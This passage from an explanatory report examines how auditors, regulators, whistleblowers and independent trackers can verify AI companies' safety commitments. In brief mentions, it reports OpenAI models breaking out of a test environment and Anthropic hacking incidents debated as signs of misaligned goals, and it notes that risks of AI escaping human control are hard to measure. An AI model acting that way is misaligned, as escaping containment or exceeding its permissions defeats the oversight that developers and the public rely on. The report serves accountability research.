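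Who chooses and pays the auditor may matter as much as access. AVERI takes donations and does not rely on AI companies for funding, but somebody would have to pay the firms that carry out regular audits. If the company being audited pays, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how large this effect can be. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, and normally hired and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly placed some factories under different rules. They assigned these factories' auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories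 also reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Pollution is also far easier to measure again than the risk from an AI model.

AI companies could copy much of this design by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors. The White House accord leaves the choice of auditor to the companies, but it also requires an independent board committee. That committee could appoint the auditor, as audit committees do at listed American companies, though this would be a weaker safeguard than assignment by an outside body.

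Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also partners with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude, so a checker should ask how Anthropic applied its rule.

### Audits against an easy standard

Even an independent auditor may prove little if the standard is easy to meet. An auditor could correctly certify that an xAI model meets the company's loose limit on lying, and a customer might take the certificate to mean the model is honest.

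In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If auditors rely on private judgment, other researchers cannot use their work to develop better standards. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be more open.

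Many promises don't depend on unsettled science. An auditor can establish whether a company finished its tests before release, who had access to the weights, and how much computing power a team received. Even an audit against a weak standard can be useful if the auditor prints the standard beside the finding, because readers will see how little the company had to do. The auditor should give separate opinions on whether the company followed its rule and whether the rule is strict enough. METR drew a similar distinction in May, when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the evidence for it.

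Cotra's objection is strongest for claims that overall risk is low. Until researchers agree on how to test such claims, an auditor can offer only a reasoned opinion and should not call it certification.

### What staff have revealed

Much of what the public knows about broken promises inside AI companies has come from employees. Outsiders would not otherwise have known that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power. Six people described the shortage to Fortune anonymously, and in the spring of 2024 they had good reason to withhold their names.

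That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to give up shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released former employees from the agreements. In July, McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and said the company was removing them.

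Agreements that penalize former staff for criticizing a company, but not for praising it, bias the evidence as well as reduce it. A company may therefore look best when its agreements are strictest. A checker should ask each company whether it uses such agreements and whether it has released everyone who signed one, and should not treat silence from former employees as a good sign.

Ordinary whistleblower laws often don't protect staff who report a broken voluntary commitment, because these laws mainly cover reports of illegal acts, and breaking a voluntary promise is usually legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to allow criticism about risks, to create anonymous channels for raising concerns with their boards, regulators and independent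 experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public when those channels fail.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Because the law also requires companies to follow their published frameworks, it can protect employees who report that a company broke its own promise. But OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate frameworks for legal compliance, so an employee who reports a breach of a voluntary framework may have less protection unless the breach also involves a catastrophic danger.

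Staff testimony needs checking too. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast. Employees may describe their own experience accurately and still be a poor guide to the whole company. Their evidence is best on specific events that should also have left a record, such as managers refusing a request for computing power.

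### What companies must tell regulators

The European Union has the broadest legal powers to demand evidence. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission require documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and order changes. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the Act since then.

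The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. They also agree to use outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

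This gives officials evidence that the public may never see. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so anyone without the full reports cannot tell whether a company gave the AI Office more than it put in its system card.

American states also collect more than they publish. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers must also regularly give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports. METR staff have written a guide to these laws, the EU code and a similar law in Illinois.

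So far, the main public result of SB 53 has been the frameworks that companies must publish. California's first summary of incidents is not due until 2027. Anthropic's account of its four incidents came from its own research post. The frameworks also have gaps. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic's has no binding terms on how the company uses models internally, and Amodei defended the omission as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

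A company's statements to a government may also be unreliable. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. Congress can compel a company to disclose more, and Mowshowitz supports Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence missing from METR's public assessment.

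### The least evidence an auditor should accept

The table gives the minimum evidence needed for each type of claim. An auditor who cannot get that much should record "unknown", even if the company's account is plausible.

| Claim | Not enough | Least evidence that should satisfy an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| "We published a framework" | A link to the current version | A dated copy of every version |
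| "We tested the model before release" | A sentence in the system card | Test logs showing the dates and the version tested, plus confirmation from any outside tester |
| "We gave outsiders access" | The tester's name | The tester's own record of what it received, when, and what it could publish |
| "Our model weights are secure" | A description of the defenses | Access records, and the results of a recent attempt by outsiders to break in |
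| "We monitor our models" | A count of the incidents found | The share of activity the monitoring covers, and how often it caught violations planted by the auditor |
| "We spent what we promised" | A total from the company | Accounts or chip-hours by project, under a definition fixed in advance, with a sample traced to the work |
| "Our review can stop a release" | A chart of the approval process | Written authority to refuse, records dated before the release, private interviews with reviewers, and any case in which they delayed or changed a launch |
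| "The risk is low" | The public risk report | The unredacted argument and its data, including unreleased models, and a published opinion that lists what the company redacted |
| "We have not reached the threshold" | A statement that the result is below it | The estimate, its margin of error and the internal wording |
| "We did this because of our commitment" | Activity that rose after the promise | Plans from before the promise, and a dated record of a decision that the promise changed |

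## Which independent trackers have held up

Most people who want to know whether AI companies keep their promises will not read the system cards themselves. They will look at a tracker, an independent project that records or scores how companies perform. Six questions help in deciding how far to trust one:

- Can another person get the same result from the same evidence?
- Does it agree with a tracker that uses different evidence?
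- Have later disclosures confirmed it?
- Does somebody keep it up to date?
- Do the people who run it gain from a particular answer?
- Has anyone acted on it?

None of the AI trackers does well on all six.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes probably the broadest tracker. The July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the fourth, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 from company documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

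The institute publishes the evidence its reviewers saw, so a reader can check the facts. But nobody can reproduce the grades, because the index has no fixed weights and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that some gave a B and others a D.

Small differences therefore mean little. The index gives OpenAI a C in its table of results and a C+ in its text. The C fits the cut-offs, since OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its score may have fallen by as little as 0.02 points. One of the seven reviewers was also new. xAI fell further, from a D to an F, which is a drop of at least 0.35 points, but it had also stopped answering the survey, which left the reviewers with less evidence.

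Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute promoted, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Neither measures whether a company keeps its safety promises. If all ten indicators in their domain counted equally, these two would make up about 3 percent of the overall grade, or at most 0.14 points. That is too little to close the gap between Anthropic and xAI, but it is seven times the gap between OpenAI's score and a C+.

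One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel has criticized both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Readers could more easily take this into account if the institute published each reviewer's grades.

The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Because companies rarely disclose what they spend on securing model weights, the index leaves this spending out and cannot show whether they kept that White House commitment.

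The survey is the most useful part of the index because companies use it to disclose things they had not published, such as how late OpenAI's outside testers finished. OpenAI still led the risk assessment domain in an edition published the same month that the company disclosed its models had broken out of a test environment. The domain covers how thoroughly a company looks for dangers, so a good grade does not mean the company has contained them.

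### Results that another person can repeat

METR's list of safety frameworks is the easiest result to repeat, because anyone can look for the documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the same six Seoul signatories as METR does as having no published framework. The Future of Life Institute's findings also match METR's for all seven signatories it covers. This agreement is reliable because the only question is whether a public document exists. METR warns that listing a framework does not mean endorsing it.

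Stelling and colleagues then scored the contents of the 12 published frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice in the 12 documents on each criterion would have scored 51 percent.

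The researchers published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute any score. One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored the fourth, and two more then reviewed the results. Because no two people scored everything separately, coder agreement can't be calculated. The researchers concede that reasonable people might differ on whether a company has "partially" addressed a criterion (25 percent) or "moderately" addressed it (50 percent).

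Stanford's yearly transparency index has better evidence of reliability. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored what 13 developers disclose on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two people separately answered all 1,300 questions and agreed on 89.4 percent. The final average and the points companies gained by responding to their draft scores suggest that about 31 percent of the first answers were yes. That would make Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, roughly 0.75, compared with about 0.51 for the White House study.

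The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. Many of the Stanford indicators cover a single fact, such as who provides a developer's computing power. The White House indicators include whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, which two careful readers can easily disagree about. The Stanford team also had two earlier editions to learn from.

### Trackers that go out of date

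AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, scored how well companies were working to prevent catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, it was last updated on September 15, 2025, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's decision to drop its duty to pause or any release of 2026. It remains a good record of what was public at the time. The institute's current tracker also uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, with newer work added.

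SaferAI's 34 percent for Anthropic has a similar problem, because it applies to the May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so a current score should come from that update. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the version number of several of the frameworks it compares, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's, so readers can see that the comparison is old.

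Updating a tracker can also make its results harder to compare over time. The average score in Stanford's index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. But for 2025 the team replaced or changed 91 of the 100 indicators and made many of them stricter. It also added new companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last with 14 points each. The 17-point drop therefore does not measure how much less companies disclose. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, and the changed indicators may account for some of that too.

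There is better evidence of a decline in individual disclosures. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions for the 2024 index but not for the 2025 one. Companies also became less willing to take part. Fourteen of the 19 companies the team contacted in 2024 wrote a report for the index, compared with only seven of 23 in 2025.

A tracker that changes its questions should score at least a few companies on both the old and new questions for one year. Readers could then see how much of a change in scores came from the companies rather than from the new questions.

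### Who runs the trackers

SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues rank that framework third, ahead of those of Google, Meta and Microsoft, and disclose the connection in footnotes. This could happen without anyone favoring G42, because advice from SaferAI would naturally produce a framework that fits SaferAI's criteria. The simplest remedy is to leave G42 out, which doesn't change the median of 18 percent or the order of the other 11 companies.

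Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on Stanford's index, joined Google in October 2025, two months before the index was published. According to Wan and colleagues, the team had finalized all the scores by the time he joined, he took no further part, and a co-author reviewed his contributions. Google did not score especially well, which also makes bias in its favor unlikely.

The Midas Project has a different kind of stake because it also campaigns for stronger rules. Its Watchtower website records changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher ends the group's account of these cases by arguing that an independent body should write the standards companies must meet, and each violation the group finds supports that argument.

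Readers can allow for this by looking at the evidence for each case. The finding on Grok Code Fast 1 rests on a test result and a numerical limit, so the group's opinions hardly affect it. On GPT-5.3-Codex, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also concluded that the framework's wording was unambiguous. The Deep Think case is weaker because it rests on an inference.

### Why agreement between trackers proves little

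Five companies appear in the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and Stanford's index, and four of them also signed the White House commitments.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues, order among these five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% | 80% | 1st |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% | 83% | 3rd |
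| Google | C | C | 20% | 77% | 2nd |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% | 67% | 4th |
| xAI | F | D | 16% | Did not sign | 5th |

The rankings are very similar. Anthropic is first or second in every column, and xAI is last wherever it appears. If the measurements were independent, they would be strong evidence that Anthropic keeps its promises better than xAI does.

But all four projects rely mainly on what companies publish about themselves. A company that writes long, careful documents will do well on all of them, whether or not its staff follow the documents. The Future of Life Institute also took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence for them, from SaferAI. Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and Stanford's index. Together, the four results are therefore weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be.

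Projects that rely on the same sources also make the same mistakes. Anthropic did not notice an eleven-month gap in its filters until August 2026, so nobody could have found it in the company's documents before then. All four projects had already published their results.

Disagreements between trackers can be more informative than agreement. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, using much the same evidence, put Google ahead on frameworks. AI Lab Watch gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues, who produced SaferAI's ratings, explain that they gave credit only for explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and promises more detailed monitoring after release, while Google's often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also considered research and model cards,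 where Google does better. The institute's reviewers praised Google's security levels and criticized Meta's coverage of chemical and biological risks. They also had newer versions of both frameworks.

Trackers that measure different things can rate the same company very differently. IBM scored 95 in Stanford's 2025 index, the highest score any company has had, but only 53 percent on the White House commitments, and METR does not count it as having a safety framework. These results are compatible because IBM discloses a great deal about how it builds its models but has not published a policy for managing severe risks.

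Stronger confirmation has to come from other kinds of evidence. METR's October review, which criticized even Anthropic's internal risk report, supports the institute's mediocre grade for the top company. No outsider has published a comparable review for most of the other companies, so the ranking has no such support.

### Records that outsiders can recalculate

Climate finance has had headline figures for years, but they have not settled the argument. Donors also publish a record of each project, which let Oxfam recalculate the total and other outside researchers find relabeled projects.

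Even with project records, audits of donors' climate labels disagreed widely. But readers can trace the disagreement to particular choices and decide which are better, instead of having to trust one side or the other as they would with only a headline figure.

The OECD collects company reports under the G7's Hiroshima process. Its standard form makes companies' answers easier to compare and provides a dated statement to check later conduct against, but it does not show whether the answers are true. The OECD has less of a stake in these reports than in climate finance, where the donors are its members. However, companies report voluntarily, and some leading developers were missing from the OECD's May 2026 list.

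Wang and colleagues and SaferAI publish item-by-item scores, the nearest AI equivalent to project records. This detail lets anyone remove the automatic points from the White House scores and see how the ranking changes. But the scores record what a researcher found in a company's documents, while an aid database lists the projects themselves. To do for AI what Oxfam did for climate finance, outsiders would need data from the companies, such as the tests run on each model or the chip-hours used for each project.

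### Whether indexes change what companies do

The best evidence for AI comes from the second edition of Stanford's index, in 2024. The team had searched for public information for the first edition, but this time it asked companies to write reports. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. This information first appeared in reports written for the index, so the companies probably would not have published it then without the index.

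The effect was limited to disclosure, which may or may not make a model safer, and a company can stop disclosing something a year later, as AI21 Labs did. The Stanford team also says that the first edition influenced the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. If so, that influence may last longer than any company's voluntary disclosures.

Ranking Digital Rights has a longer record. Since 2015 it has scored technology and telecommunications companies on how well they respect users' rights. A 2024 study by Kogen examined its 2018 index using the organization's internal documents and interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Wang and colleagues summarize the study as finding that the index strengthened social movements by providing clear, newsworthy and flexible information. On this account, campaigners were important to the ranking's effect.

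Some company staff also find such rankings useful. Ranking Digital Rights (2023) quotes Carlo Manuel Drauth, who works on human rights at Telefónica, saying it "always helps" to have an accepted benchmark when arguing for changes inside the company. Telefónica was at the top of the ranking, though, and staff at a company near the bottom might disagree. Ranking Digital Rights was also describing its own influence.

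Later results suggest that laws and owners affect companies' transparency more than the index does. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) found that the largest technology companies were stagnating and in some cases becoming less transparent. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights reports that Chinese companies became more transparent under pressure from regulators, while X had the sharpest drop in the index's history after Elon Musk bought it. Ranking Digital Rights itself suggested that new reporting rules might explain improvements by telecom operators in Africa, Asia and Latin America. None of this evidence compares ranked companies with similar unranked ones, so it cannot show how much the index added.

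An index can also encourage the wrong kind of improvement, since a company can raise its SaferAI score just by rewriting its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may lead companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A tracker of written promises therefore needs to be paired with one that checks what companies do.

### What to use each method for

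| Method | Examples | Trust it for | Do not trust it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document counts | METR's list of frameworks | Whether a company published what it promised | Whether the document is any good |
| Yes-or-no rubrics | The White House study, Stanford's index | What a company has disclosed on each point | What it does in private, or gaps of a few points between companies |
| Expert grades | The AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings | Large differences between companies, and the reasons experts give | Exact ranks, or small changes from one edition to the next |
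| Release logs | The Midas Project's Watchtower | Particular violations, where the log quotes the rule and the company's reply | How often companies keep their promises |
| Version archives | METR's list of policy versions, companies' own archives | What a company weakened or removed, and when | Whether it followed either version |
| Self-report questionnaires | The OECD's collection, the Future of Life Institute's survey | Dated statements to compare with later conduct | Proof that the statements are true |

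Readers cannot use release logs to calculate how often companies keep their promises, because the logs mostly record violations. A log that lists five broken promises does not show whether the companies kept five others or 500. Recording every major release, including those where the checker found nothing wrong, would solve this.

Version archives and release logs work best together. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific limits on dangerous abilities. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, and in August it published a final framework without those limits. Spotting the conflict requires both the archived draft, which shows the limits, and the test results, which show that Grok 4 exceeded them.
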